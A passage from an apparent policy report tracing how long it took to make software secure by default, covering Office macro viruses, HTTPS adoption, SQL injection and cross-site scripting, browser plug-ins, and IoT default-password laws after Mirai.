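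The Department of Energy rated the risk of damage from Melissa as low, partly because Word would warn users, but the virus still spread widely within the department. The warning relied on users to judge a document by its sender. Melissa came from a colleague or friend, so someone who followed the advice carefully might well have clicked "Enable Macros". Users of agents face a similar problem when a request for approval looks like part of the task they requested.

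Estimates of the harm differ widely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (1999) put the number of infected computers at more than a million, ten times the CERT figure. The usual cost figure, more than $80 million, comes from Smith's plea agreement, as the department's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002) shows. Eighty million dollars was also the top threshold for such losses in the federal sentencing table at the time, which may be why the lawyers settled on it. Melissa still shut down mail systems at many large organisations, so it is a reasonable choice for the first large loss.

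### ILOVEYOU and the Outlook update

ILOVEYOU spread by the same route in May 2000, but it was a script rather than a macro virus. A script is a short program, and Windows ran this one when the user opened the attachment, LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.VBS. Windows normally hid the ".VBS", so many people saw what looked like a text file. The script sent itself to everyone in the user's address books and overwrote picture, video and music files.

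CERT had reports involving more than 420,000 internet hosts by 6 p.m. on the first day, 4 May. The health service for American veterans received 7 million of the messages, compared with 750,000 during Melissa. Early estimates of worldwide damage ranged from $100 million to over $10 billion, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) would not endorse any total because the range was so wide. At least 14 versions appeared, and some got past filters set up to catch the original.

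Microsoft responded within weeks with a security update for Outlook. The updated version blocked attachments that were programs or scripts, and asked the user before letting another program read the address book or send mail. The attachment block was much stronger than a warning because users could not click past it. The update annoyed people who had good reasons to email programs or whose other software needed the address book.

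But existing users had to install the update themselves, and it did not block Word documents, because businesses routinely emailed them to one another. The update would have slowed Melissa by making Outlook ask the user before sending 50 messages, but macros could still steal passwords or damage files. Microsoft built the protections into the next version of Outlook, released in 2001, so new customers got them automatically.

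### Signed macros and the Gates memo

Microsoft also tried to separate trusted macros from the rest. Developers could add a digital signature to a macro, showing who signed it and whether anyone had changed it since. Office 2000 automatically ran macros signed by people the user had already chosen to trust, according to *Office 2000 Security*. In Office XP, released in 2001, the main programs disabled unsigned macros by default.

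That was close to a secure default, but signing took developers time and money, and many didn't bother. Cadzow's *Microsoft Office*, an Australian guide, explained that many add-ins would not work unless users lowered the security level. Lowering it for one add-in also lowered it for every infected document that arrived later. Once running, Melissa could change the setting itself. In 2003 Microsoft fixed a flaw that let unsigned macros run at any security level (Microsoft's *Security Bulletin*).

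Meanwhile, Microsoft was losing the confidence of its business customers, mainly over other products. In the summer of 2001 a program called Code Red spread among servers running Microsoft's web software without anyone opening an attachment, and another, Nimda, followed in September. The research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to look for a different web server. In December researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Windows XP, which Microsoft had promoted as its most secure version of Windows.

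On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security. He gave the changes to Outlook as a good example. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for several weeks while developers took security training and searched their code for flaws.

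The memo changed how Microsoft wrote software, but it did not settle how Office should handle macros. Customers who were unhappy with Microsoft's web server could switch to Apache, which was free and already popular. They had fewer alternatives to Office, which took an estimated 89% of its market's revenue in 1997, according to GAO. This difference in competition may help explain why Microsoft fixed its server software sooner, though flaws that attackers can exploit without a user clicking anything are also more urgent.

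### The button comes back

By 2007 macro viruses were no longer a big threat, according to Cadzow. Criminals had found easier methods, scanners had improved, and newer versions of Office disabled unsigned macros. That same year, Microsoft made macros easier to enable.

Office 2007 opened the document with its macros disabled and showed a bar at the top that let the user enable them. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* listed maintaining "user productivity" among its principles. The change improved security, because people no longer had to lower the setting for all documents to run one macro. But it also meant that a criminal only had to persuade someone to click. Office 2010 made this even easier by putting an "Enable Content" button on the bar itself.

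Macro malware returned in about 2014. By February 2015 the security writer Graham Cluley was reporting on banking malware that spread through Word macros. A typical document looked like an invoice and contained a false message that the reader had to enable content to see the rest. The warning bar mentioned a danger, but people who wanted to read the invoice had a reason to click. Microsoft said macros still appealed to attackers because victims were likely to enable them.

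In 2016 Microsoft gave companies a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet, with no button to override it, but left it off by default. Ducklin points out in *Office macro security* that a user without an IT department had to find the setting in the policy editor or change the Windows registry, a database of settings that most people never open. Microsoft waited six years before switching the protection on for ordinary users.

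### The 2022 block

Microsoft announced in February 2022 that it would turn the block on by default. Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to files that come from the internet, including email attachments. When someone opens a marked file that contains macros, Office now shows a red banner without an "Enable Content" button. To run the macros, the user has to close the file, open its properties and tick "Unblock". A criminal can still talk someone through these steps, but that takes more persuasion than getting them to click a button.

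Early testers got the block on 12 April, and Microsoft then began sending it to the main group of subscribers. On 7 July it withdrew the block from those subscribers "based on feedback", according to the notice quoted in AskWoody's *dear microsoft dont give up on this please*. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft did not announce the withdrawal properly and, only after users asked, confirmed that it was temporary.

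The complaints came largely from organisations that shared documents through cloud services, including Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint. They considered those servers their own, but Windows could treat files from them as coming from the internet, so useful macros stopped working. Microsoft rewrote its instructions to explain how to mark such servers as trusted and announced on 20 July that it was resuming the rollout.

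Microsoft began rolling out the block to the main group again on 27 July 2022, and companies on the slowest update schedule got it on 10 January 2023, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. The block applies only on Windows, and macros can still run if they have a trusted signature, if the file is in a folder the user has marked as trusted, or if the user enabled them before the change.

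### What criminals did next

The block seems to have worked, at least against macros. The email security company Proofpoint described a "monumental shift" in criminals' methods and attributed it largely to Microsoft. In the attacks Proofpoint tracked, the use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Its report *The Human Factor 2023* (2023) said that the use of Office macros had "collapsed".

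The 66% fall came before the block had permanently reached most users. This is partly because Microsoft had already disabled Excel 4.0 macros, an older kind, by January 2022, according to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors Continue Abusing Microsoft Office Products in Phishing Campaigns* (2022). Vumetric's *Threat Actors Pivot Around Microsoft’s Macro-Blocking in Office* (2022) reports that the decline began around the time Microsoft was planning that change. Criminals also had months of notice about the later block, and some probably switched to other methods before it took effect. The decline is hard to dispute, although Proofpoint's figures cover only the attacks it saw.

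Proofpoint found that the use of container files and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175% over the same eight months. A container file holds other files, as a zip archive does. Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container, but the files inside did not always inherit it, so the new block could miss them. In June 2022, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2022) warned that criminals were also inserting stolen conversations into their emails to make the emails look genuine.

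After the block, some criminals who had used macros found other ways into people's computers, but no single method replaced macros, and criminals had to keep experimenting. This probably made their work harder. Proofpoint (2023) reported that even Emotet, a large criminal operation that had relied on macros, was slow to adapt. But none of these figures shows that fewer people lost money or data.

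### Counting the years

Word was already in mass use when Concept appeared in August 1995, so the security gap and the warning lag both start then. The harm lag starts with Melissa in March 1999. The end date is harder to choose because the default in Office XP was arguably secure, but Microsoft replaced it in 2007.

| Secure default | Warning lag | Harm lag |
|---|---|---|
| Office XP disables unsigned macros (2001) | 6 years | 2 years |
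| Office blocks macros from the internet (July 2022) | 27 years | 23 years |

The second row is the better measure because many people kept older versions of Office for years after 2001 or lowered the setting to make their add-ins work, and the same class of attack later returned against the default settings. Still, the first row shows that the danger varied over time. Macros were a minor problem for several years in the 2000s, and much of the avoidable harm came after 2014.

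### What moved Microsoft

Microsoft has never fully explained why it acted in 2022. TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* called the reason for the timing unclear, and Microsoft declined to comment. Microsoft's announcement, *Helping users stay safe* (2022), mentioned both the rise in remote work and ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. It quoted a warning that such attacks were "crippling governments and businesses".

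Ransomware is the most plausible explanation. A virus like Concept wasted people's time, but with ransomware, one click on an infected invoice could shut down a hospital. The victims included Microsoft's largest customers. The main weakness of this explanation is that criminals were already using macros to spread ransomware in 2016, when Microsoft built the block but left it off.

The July pause helps explain the delay. Companies whose macros stopped working knew to blame Microsoft, and their complaints got the block temporarily withdrawn. People whose computers caught a virus were more likely to blame the criminal, or themselves for clicking. Microsoft would have faced the same complaints if it had blocked macros at any time since 1995, and probably worse ones when more offices depended on macros and it could not easily update every copy of Office over the internet.

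No law or court ruling required the change. Security specialists had asked for it for about 20 years, and their arguments had not become much stronger. But the losses to Microsoft's customers had grown, and by 2022 they seem to have outweighed the inconvenience of blocking macros. The evidence for this is mostly the timing and Microsoft's brief account.

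## How long did it take to secure the early web?

It took 23 years from the first clear warning for encryption to cover most web browsing on desktop computers. Another nine years passed before Chrome, the most popular browser, asked users before loading an unencrypted page. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent SQL injection and cross-site scripting, but both still rank among the worst software flaws.

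Microsoft could change Word's default on its own, but nobody has that control over the web. Browser makers, website owners and hosting companies all had to make changes, and most of them had little to gain by going first.

### What HTTPS protects

HTTP, the web's original protocol, sends pages as readable text, so anyone along the route can read or change them, including a stranger on the same café wifi. HTTPS sends the same pages over an encrypted connection. As Felt, Barnes and colleagues explain in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017), this keeps the contents private, prevents anyone from altering them on the way, and assures the browser that it has reached the right site. To prove its identity, a site needs a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a web address.

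A certificate doesn't prove that a site is honest. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that, by some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate legitimate sites to steal passwords, use HTTPS.

The danger of unencrypted traffic was public knowledge before most people had heard of the web. In February 1994 CERT/CC warned that intruders were recording the start of remote-login and file-transfer sessions, including the passwords. The intruders had already captured login details for tens of thousands of systems. CERT/CC said the only effective long-term solution was to stop sending reusable passwords unencrypted.

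Netscape, which made the leading early browser, developed an encryption system called SSL that same year and released it publicly in 1995. HTTPS is HTTP sent through SSL or its successor, TLS. So the web had encryption almost from the start, but for years sites used it mainly for payments and logins.

### Firesheep

Many sites encrypted only the login page, which protected the password but not the rest of the visit. After someone logs in, a site gives their browser a cookie, a code the browser sends back with every request to identify the user. These sites let the cookie travel unencrypted, so anyone on the same open wifi network could copy it and use the account.

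On 24 October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that showed the names and photos of people on the network who were using insecure sites. Double-clicking on someone opened their account. In codebutler's *Firesheep* (2010), Butler wrote that people had talked the problem "to death" while popular websites kept failing to fix it. People downloaded Firesheep more than 339,000 times within days, according to eWeek's *New Twitter Session Hijacking Tool Follows Firesheep*.

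The maker of that second tool expected most websites to leave encryption off for some time, and concluded that "the only option is to educate people". But education could do very little, because visitors could not encrypt a page that the site sent unencrypted and could only avoid logging in on public wifi. Facebook offered HTTPS as an optional setting in January 2011 but did not make it the default for everyone until mid-2013.

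In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, had leaked about the agency's mass collection of internet traffic. Encryption, which had seemed like protection against thieves on café Wi-Fi, now also looked like protection against governments. Felt and colleagues link the industry's push for HTTPS to public attention to surveillance and tampering. YouTube moved to HTTPS in 2014 and Wikipedia in 2015.

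Most smaller sites did not follow. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), a study of people's browsing, found that about 85% of the encrypted data it recorded in 2016 came from 20 domains, and about 65% came from Google and Facebook alone.

### Free certificates

Small sites had a good reason to delay adopting HTTPS. In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering a single address. Aas and colleagues report that installing one often took an administrator over an hour, and the owner had to repeat the work every year or so. In a 2013 study, only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and about 13% were set up so badly that some visitors could not reach the site.

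The site's owner bore the expense and risk of switching to HTTPS, while visitors got most of the benefit. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* (Aertsen, 2016) blamed the delay on technical complexity and "adverse economic incentives." The owner of a cooking blog had little reason to spend $178 and risk breaking the site to give readers protection they weren't asking for.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public on 3 December 2015. People from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan had started it. Its certificates were free, and software on the website's server requested, installed and renewed them automatically. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, and it had spent only about $3 million in 2018.

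Another authority had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but certificates that were both free and automated were new. A hosting company could now switch on HTTPS for all its customers without billing them or asking them to do anything. One blogging service had certificates for 1.3 million addresses, so the people who wrote those blogs had encryption by default.

Let's Encrypt's certificates also worked in existing browsers immediately, because an established authority, IdenTrust, vouched for Let's Encrypt. Several earlier schemes had failed because they needed browsers to change before any site could benefit, and browser makers had no reason to change until sites did.

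Let's Encrypt was responsible for only part of the spread of encryption. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 consistently popular sites, and the number without encryption fell by 41,780, from 62,142 in September 2015 to 20,362 in January 2019. By then, 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt certificates, so it can explain at most 72% of the drop, and less if some of those sites had switched from other authorities. Popular sites could also afford certificates more easily than most sites.

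### Pressure from browsers and search

Google started using HTTPS as a minor factor in its search rankings in 2014, which gave website owners a commercial reason to switch. Browser makers restricted some new features to encrypted pages, and the White House ordered federal websites to use HTTPS. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (2025), by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues at Mozilla, lists several of these influences but does not separate their effects.

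Chrome then began warning users about unencrypted (HTTP) pages, in stages described in VentureBeat's *Chrome will start marking all HTTP sites as not secure in July* (2018). In January 2017 it began labelling these pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. In October it extended the label to HTTP pages where users entered any data, and in July 2018 to all HTTP pages.

Much of the shift to HTTPS came before the last stage, when Chrome introduced the full label. By then, 83 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37 when Google announced its plans nearly two years earlier (Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*), but the figure had already reached 81 by February (Google, 2018). Site owners seem to have responded to the prospect of a warning beside their name, which could drive customers away. Visitors didn't have to understand encryption for this to work.

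*Clash of the Trackers* (2019) followed about 5,100 publishers' sites and found that the share using HTTPS rose from 62% in September 2017 to 80% in January 2018, then to about 92% by April 2019. Chrome changed its label in October 2017, between the first two measurements. This timing also suggests that the label caused the initial jump, but doesn't prove it, because free certificates were spreading over the same months.

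### How much browsing was encrypted

The worldwide figures below come from Kerschbaumer and colleagues, eWeek, Duo's *Google marks popular sites as not secure for using HTTP* (2018) and the annual report (2019) of ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt.

| Date | Share of page loads encrypted |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Under 30% |
| December 2015 | 39.5% |
| August 2016 | About 46% |
| July 2018 | About 73% |
| Late 2019 | Over 80% |
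| End of 2024 | Over 80% |

Growth slowed sharply after 2019. Kerschbaumer and colleagues think this is because more people came online in less developed countries, where HTTPS is less common. The 2024 figure is too low because Firefox's older measurement method under-reports HTTPS. With a newer method, they found in early 2025 that about 92% of page loads used HTTPS and 2.4% used ordinary HTTP. The remaining 5.5% went to addresses on local networks, such as the settings page of a home router. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures for Chrome, which rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and have also changed little since then.

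Even the way people use tabs can change the measured share of encrypted page loads. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search Google, which is encrypted, and visit the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so only one page load in ten is encrypted. The other presses "Back" after each result and reloads Google every time, so about half of the loads are encrypted. A difference of a few points between two surveys therefore means very little, but a rise from under 30% to over 80% is far too large to dismiss this way.

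Page loads are also a poor measure of how many sites were secure. In July 2018, about 73% of page loads were encrypted, but Duo reported that Chrome's new "Not secure" label would have applied to more than half of the million most popular sites. People spend most of their time on a few large sites, and those had switched to HTTPS first. Progress also varied by region. In early 2025, Firefox users loaded 96.8% of pages over HTTPS in North America and 51.2% in Sudan.

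### From a label to a default

People could have protected themselves a little earlier by switching on a Firefox mode that asks before loading any unencrypted page. Only about two million users ever did, and about a third of them switched it off again. By comparison, Kerschbaumer and colleagues had data from more than 140 million users in a single month. They concluded that users need security built in by default.

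Chrome introduced a similar option in 2022, and Google turned it on for everyone in October 2026, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. They explained that people overlook the "Not secure" label, which appears only after the unencrypted connection has exposed their data. Some connections are too brief for a label, for example when an old HTTP link immediately forwards the browser to an encrypted page. An attacker needs only one unencrypted connection to send someone to a malicious page.

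Google could hardly have done this much earlier. In 2015, asking users before every unencrypted page would have interrupted them on more than half of the pages they opened, and they would probably have switched browsers. By 2025, when Thompson and colleagues tested the new default, the typical user saw fewer than one warning a week. Free certificates had made encryption common enough that it was practical to warn people about the remaining unencrypted pages.

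### SQL injection and cross-site scripting

HTTPS protects a page on its way to the reader, but it cannot help if the website treats a stranger's text as instructions. The hacker magazine *Phrack* described one such flaw, SQL injection, in December 1998. An ordinary user can trigger it by accident. Suppose a library's website looks up borrowers by surname and puts the surname between single quotation marks in a database command. If someone types "O'Brien", the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the surname, tries to read "Brien" as part of the command and returns an error. An attacker would instead type text that the database can run as part of the command.

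With the parameterised query, described earlier, O'Brien is just a surname. Programmers have had this fix since the early days of the problem.

In February 2000, CERT issued an advisory about cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses a website to run code in its visitors' browsers. If a recipe site, for example, pastes readers' comments straight into its pages, a reader can put the code for bold type around the word "delicious", and every visitor will see the word in bold. A comment could also contain a script, which browsers would run as if it came from the recipe site. The script could then take actions in the account of any visitor who was logged in.

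In October 2005 Samy Kamkar used this flaw to spread a script on the social network MySpace. When logged-in users viewed an affected profile, the script copied itself into their own profiles and added a line calling Samy their hero. It spread to more than a million profiles in less than a day.

The main fix is to convert special characters before displaying someone else's text, so the browser shows the code for bold type instead of applying it. Programmers originally had to remember to do this everywhere. Web frameworks, the ready-made code many sites run on, later made it automatic. Django did so by 2008 and Ruby on Rails in 2010. Browser makers added a second layer of protection, Content Security Policy, which lets a site restrict which scripts its pages can run.

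Cross-site scripting and SQL injection remain common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks them first and second. A year earlier they were first and third. The 2025 list draws on 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

The fixes could have made the average website safer even though these flaws still rank near the top, because the rankings compare types of flaw with one another. The rankings also count mistakes in obscure add-ons as well as in popular products. By MITRE's count, attackers are known to have exploited only seven of the cross-site scripting flaws behind the 2025 list and four of the SQL injection flaws.

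The flaw is still second on the list after 27 years, despite having a simple and reliable fix, mainly because nobody can apply the fix from outside the site. A hosting company can encrypt a million sites at once, but it can't easily rewrite their database commands, and those commands never reach the browser. Each programmer has to use the safe method every time, and one missed line can leave a site open to attack. Frameworks help with new code, but many sites still run old code, and programmers can bypass the protection when it gets in their way. Decades of advice have not eliminated the flaw, even though programmers know much more about security than ordinary users do.

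### Plug-ins

Browser plug-ins, which are programs that give a browser extra abilities, ended differently because browser makers eventually removed them. In 1996 Microsoft introduced ActiveX, which let a web page install a program with much the same powers as the user. Internet Explorer checked who had signed the program and asked the user whether to trust it. In early 1997 members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, demonstrated an ActiveX program that could add a bank transfer to the user's accounting software without the user noticing.

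Flash, later owned by Adobe, became the standard way to show animations, games and video, but it had a long series of serious security flaws. Apple never allowed it on the iPhone, which gave websites a strong reason to find a replacement, and browser makers gradually added built-in video playback. Adobe announced in 2017 that it would retire Flash. Browser makers made it progressively harder to run, and Adobe ended support on 31 December 2020.

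Removing Flash protected everyone, including people who had never changed a setting. It was feasible only because most sites no longer needed Flash by then. Even so, some old games and school lessons stopped working. Microsoft's current browser, Edge, still supports ActiveX in a compatibility mode that companies use for old internal sites.

### The lags

For plug-ins, the warning lag in the table starts with the ActiveX demonstration and ends with Flash.

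| Weakness | First demonstration | Secure default | Warning lag | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted traffic | 1994 | Most desktop page loads encrypted (2017) | 23 years | Large sites, certificate authorities, browser makers |
| Unencrypted traffic | 1994 | Chrome asks first (2026) | 32 years | Google |
| SQL injection | 1998 | None | Nearly 28 years so far | Framework authors |
| Cross-site scripting | 2000 | None | Nearly 27 years so far | Framework authors, browser makers |
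| Plug-ins | 1997 | Flash ends (2020) | Nearly 24 years | Apple, browser makers, Adobe |

The 32-year figure better fits the strict definition of a secure default, because one unencrypted connection is enough for an attack. But it overstates how long most people waited, since they got most of the benefit between 2014 and 2019. If mass use of the web began around 1996, the security gap lasted 21 or 30 years, depending on the end date.

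Harm lags are much harder to work out. The 1994 password thefts were a large loss but did not involve the web, and no single theft of web traffic seems to have forced the move to HTTPS. Firesheep was a demonstration, and the Snowden documents concerned surveillance. For SQL injection, a reasonable starting point is 2004, when an intruder used it to break into the card payment processor CardSystems and exposed tens of millions of card accounts. Counted from then, the lag is 22 years so far. Cross-site scripting has no obvious first large loss, since the MySpace script embarrassed the company more than it harmed users.

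The gaps that allow SQL injection and cross-site scripting have not closed, though the encryption gap mostly has. Chrome's new default warning does not cover private addresses such as home routers, for which trusted certificates are still difficult to get, and users can click past it or turn it off. Encryption methods also need replacing over time. On 3 December 2026 Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting one common type of certificate authority key, as part of a move towards encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Sites that depend on those keys have just over three months to get new certificates, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning.

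## How long did it take to set security rules for connected devices?

The United Kingdom banned shared default passwords on new consumer devices in April 2024, about 12 years after a hacker used such passwords to take over some 420,000 devices. A narrower California law took effect in 2020, and a much broader European Union law will not fully apply until December 2027. These laws do little to protect the routers and cameras that people already own.

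Governments did more about the security of connected devices than about that of macros or the early web, partly because no single company could change the products of hundreds of device makers.

### Cheap devices and other people's losses

A maker that gives every camera the same password can print it in one manual, and support staff can tell it to any customer who calls. If each camera has its own password, the maker has to print individual labels and help customers who lose their passwords. Updates cost more than unique passwords, because the maker has to keep paying programmers after it sells the camera. A company that earns a few dollars per camera has little money for that. The company that sells the camera may not have written its software, since many brands buy the same chips and code from the same suppliers.

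As with used cars and agents, shoppers could not tell which products were secure. After buying, owners had little reason to worry, because a hijacked camera usually kept working. Criminals mostly used hijacked devices in distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The website and its users suffered the loss, which made it a clear externality.

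Sometimes the owners were the victims. In January 2012 a hacker posted links to live video from nearly 700 home cameras sold by TRENDnet, a California company. The video showed babies asleep in cribs and adults going about their day (Kerr, 2013, *FTC settles complaint over hacked security cameras*).

That same year, an anonymous researcher used default passwords to log in to about 420,000 devices and surveyed the internet with them. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting network, Carna, as the first botnet (a network of hijacked machines) built from connected devices in this way. Carna did little damage, and makers kept shipping devices with the same passwords.

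### Mirai

Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016. Each infected device searched random internet addresses for other devices and tried factory logins from a list of 62. When one worked, it reported the address to a server, which installed Mirai on the new device. Antonakakis and colleagues tracked the spread through 4.7 million unused internet addresses, which received a share of these random searches. Mirai infected 834 devices in the first minute and about 64,500 in the first 20 hours. The number of infected devices levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September.

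On 21 September Mirai attacked KrebsOnSecurity, a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. Criminals had often targeted the site before, but this attack was 35 times the size of the average one. Nine days later someone published Mirai's code, and rival groups started running their own versions.

One of those groups attacked Dyn on 21 October. Dyn ran part of the system that converts web addresses into IP addresses, the numbers computers use to find each other, so the attack kept many people from reaching Twitter, Netflix, PayPal or Reddit. About 71% of the 107,000 IP addresses in the attack matched devices infected with Mirai, so other machines may also have taken part. The group was probably targeting gaming services rather than all those sites, because the Dyn addresses under attack handled traffic for PlayStation and the group was attacking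 other gaming services that day.

Mirai peaked at about 600,000 devices five weeks after the Dyn attack. A new version caused this peak by exploiting a software flaw in home routers, many of them in Europe, rather than default passwords. Around 900,000 customers of Deutsche Telekom, a German internet provider, lost their connections. They noticed at once and knew whom to call, and Deutsche Telekom updated its routers remotely within days. By late February 2017, Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices.

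The owners of infected devices and the victims of the attacks mostly lived in different countries. On the day of the Krebs attack, 41.5% of infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while half of Mirai's targets over the following months were in the United States. A camera owner in Colombia had no reason to buy a more secure model to protect an American website, and American regulators had no power over cameras in Colombia.

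Internet providers could help without waiting for device owners or makers to act. Ten networks had 44% of the devices infected with Mirai. On the largest, Telefónica Colombia, infections fell by 98.5% in five months, and Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the company took action. It could have blocked the connections Mirai used without replacing any cameras.

### The American cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, was the first regulator to act. It had no rules for connected devices, so it used a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under that law it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can get an order telling the company what to do and seek fines if the company disobeys.

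In September 2013, the FTC alleged that TRENDnet had described its cameras as "secure" although anyone with a camera's internet address could watch its video. The FTC approved a final order in February 2014 that requires outside assessments of TRENDnet's security every two years for 20 years. The company also had to tell customers about the flaw and give them two years of free help with updating or removing their cameras (FTC, 2014).

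The second case, in 2016, involved ASUS, a Taiwanese company that had shipped its routers with "admin" as both username and password. Hackers had broken into more than 12,900 storage devices connected to the routers. ASUS also accepted 20 years of outside audits.

D-Link, another Taiwanese maker of routers and cameras, contested a lawsuit the FTC filed in January 2017. That September a judge dismissed the claim that D-Link's practices were unfair, because the FTC had not shown that any customer had actually been harmed. The judge let the claims about misleading advertising proceed, and D-Link settled in 2019. It agreed to a security programme with ten years of outside assessments and paid no fine.

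The D-Link ruling exposed a serious weakness in this approach. The law covered harm to consumers, but most of Mirai's victims had no connection to the companies that made the devices. It was also harder to accuse a company of deception if it had said nothing about security. And each case bound only one company, though the passwords Mirai used came from the devices of dozens of companies.

### From a code of practice to a law

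California passed SB-327 in 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. It requires makers to give connected devices "reasonable" security features. A device that people can log in to from outside the home network meets this standard if it has its own unique password or makes the user choose one before first use. The law has no specific rule on updates. Private citizens cannot sue under it, and there is little public sign that California's prosecutors have used it.

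The British government started with a voluntary code of practice in 2018 and then led work on a European standard, according to techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*. ETSI, a European standards body, published that standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. It covers 13 areas, beginning with default passwords, ways to report flaws, and software updates. Manufacturers did not have to follow the standard, but it gave lawmakers a model to copy.

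The British law took three of its requirements from the standard. According to the government's *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, makers may not use universal default or easily guessable passwords, and they must publish a way to report security problems and the minimum period for which they will supply updates. Parliament passed the law in December 2022 and gave companies until 29 April 2024 to comply.

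The third requirement is weaker than it sounds because the law sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by announcing a very short one. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* explains that makers also declare their own compliance, and that nobody has to test the product first. But the potential penalties are much heavier than anything the FTC could impose on TRENDnet. Cooley's *European Tech Regulation* lists fines of up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues and powers to recall products, in addition to the main fine.

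### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 and member states in October, and it entered into force that December. It covers most hardware and software with a data connection, a much wider range than the British law does. (A later section takes up whether that includes AI agents.)

The act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The duties apply even to products sold years ago.

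The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. Products will need secure default settings and must have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. Makers will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people normally use the product for less time. Where practical, the updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Products on the market by then are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies them.

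Since August 2025, older EU legislation on radio equipment has meanwhile required security protections in most new wireless devices that connect to the internet. Like the British law, it does not guarantee buyers a set number of years of updates.

### An American label with no products

The United States chose a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, which the Biden administration announced in July 2023. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the program, and its *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) says that participating makers of wireless consumer products must follow the program's rules.

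By December 2026 no product carried the label. The FCC paused the scheme in June 2025 because UL Solutions, the testing company it had picked to lead the work, had ties to China. Neenan (2026) reported that UL stepped down in December 2025. The FCC chose the ioXt Alliance to replace it in April 2026.

The security requirements and the tests for them are still undecided, according to Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). The FCC is also still asking for public comment on basic matters such as the label's design and what to do about products that break the rules, according to Geller's *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (2026). Comments are due in late December, and the commissioner in charge wants labels on products in 2027.

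A label could help shoppers, but manufacturers have a reason not to participate because the FCC declined to protect participants from lawsuits. Wiley warns companies to weigh the marketing advantage against the risk of making security claims. TRENDnet, for example, got into trouble with the FTC after calling its products "secure".

The rules differ most in who can punish a company that ignores them:

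| Rule | Takes effect | Enforcer | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC orders | 2014, 2016, 2019 | FTC | Fines if the company breaks its order |
| California's SB-327 | January 2020 | State and local prosecutors | None stated in the law |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | June 2020 | Nobody | None |
| British law | April 2024 | Office for Product Safety and Standards | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
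| Cyber Resilience Act | September 2026 and December 2027 | National authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| Cyber Trust Mark | Perhaps 2027 | FCC | Not settled |

### Have makers complied?

The best long-running measure covers only one of the three British requirements, a public way to report flaws. In yearly surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, the share of device makers worldwide that had one rose from about 10% in 2018 to a little over a third in 2024. The law probably contributed to that rise, but the rise began well before the law took effect. Most makers surveyed still had no public way to report flaws in 2024, although publishing a contact address costs almost nothing. Some of them may not sell in Britain, where the law applies.

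There is less evidence on passwords, which matter more. Attackers still try to guess them. Before the British law took effect, the consumer group Which? set up a home full of smart devices and counted 2,684 attempts in one week to guess weak passwords on five of them, EM360Tech reported. That is about 77 per device per day. A unique password defeats nearly all such guesses, so a maker that complies with the law protects its customers.

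Which? also called for strong enforcement. As of December 2026, the British regulator does not seem to have publicised any large fine. It may have settled cases quietly, or companies may have complied without being fined, but makers of very cheap cameras have not yet seen a competitor punished.

### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

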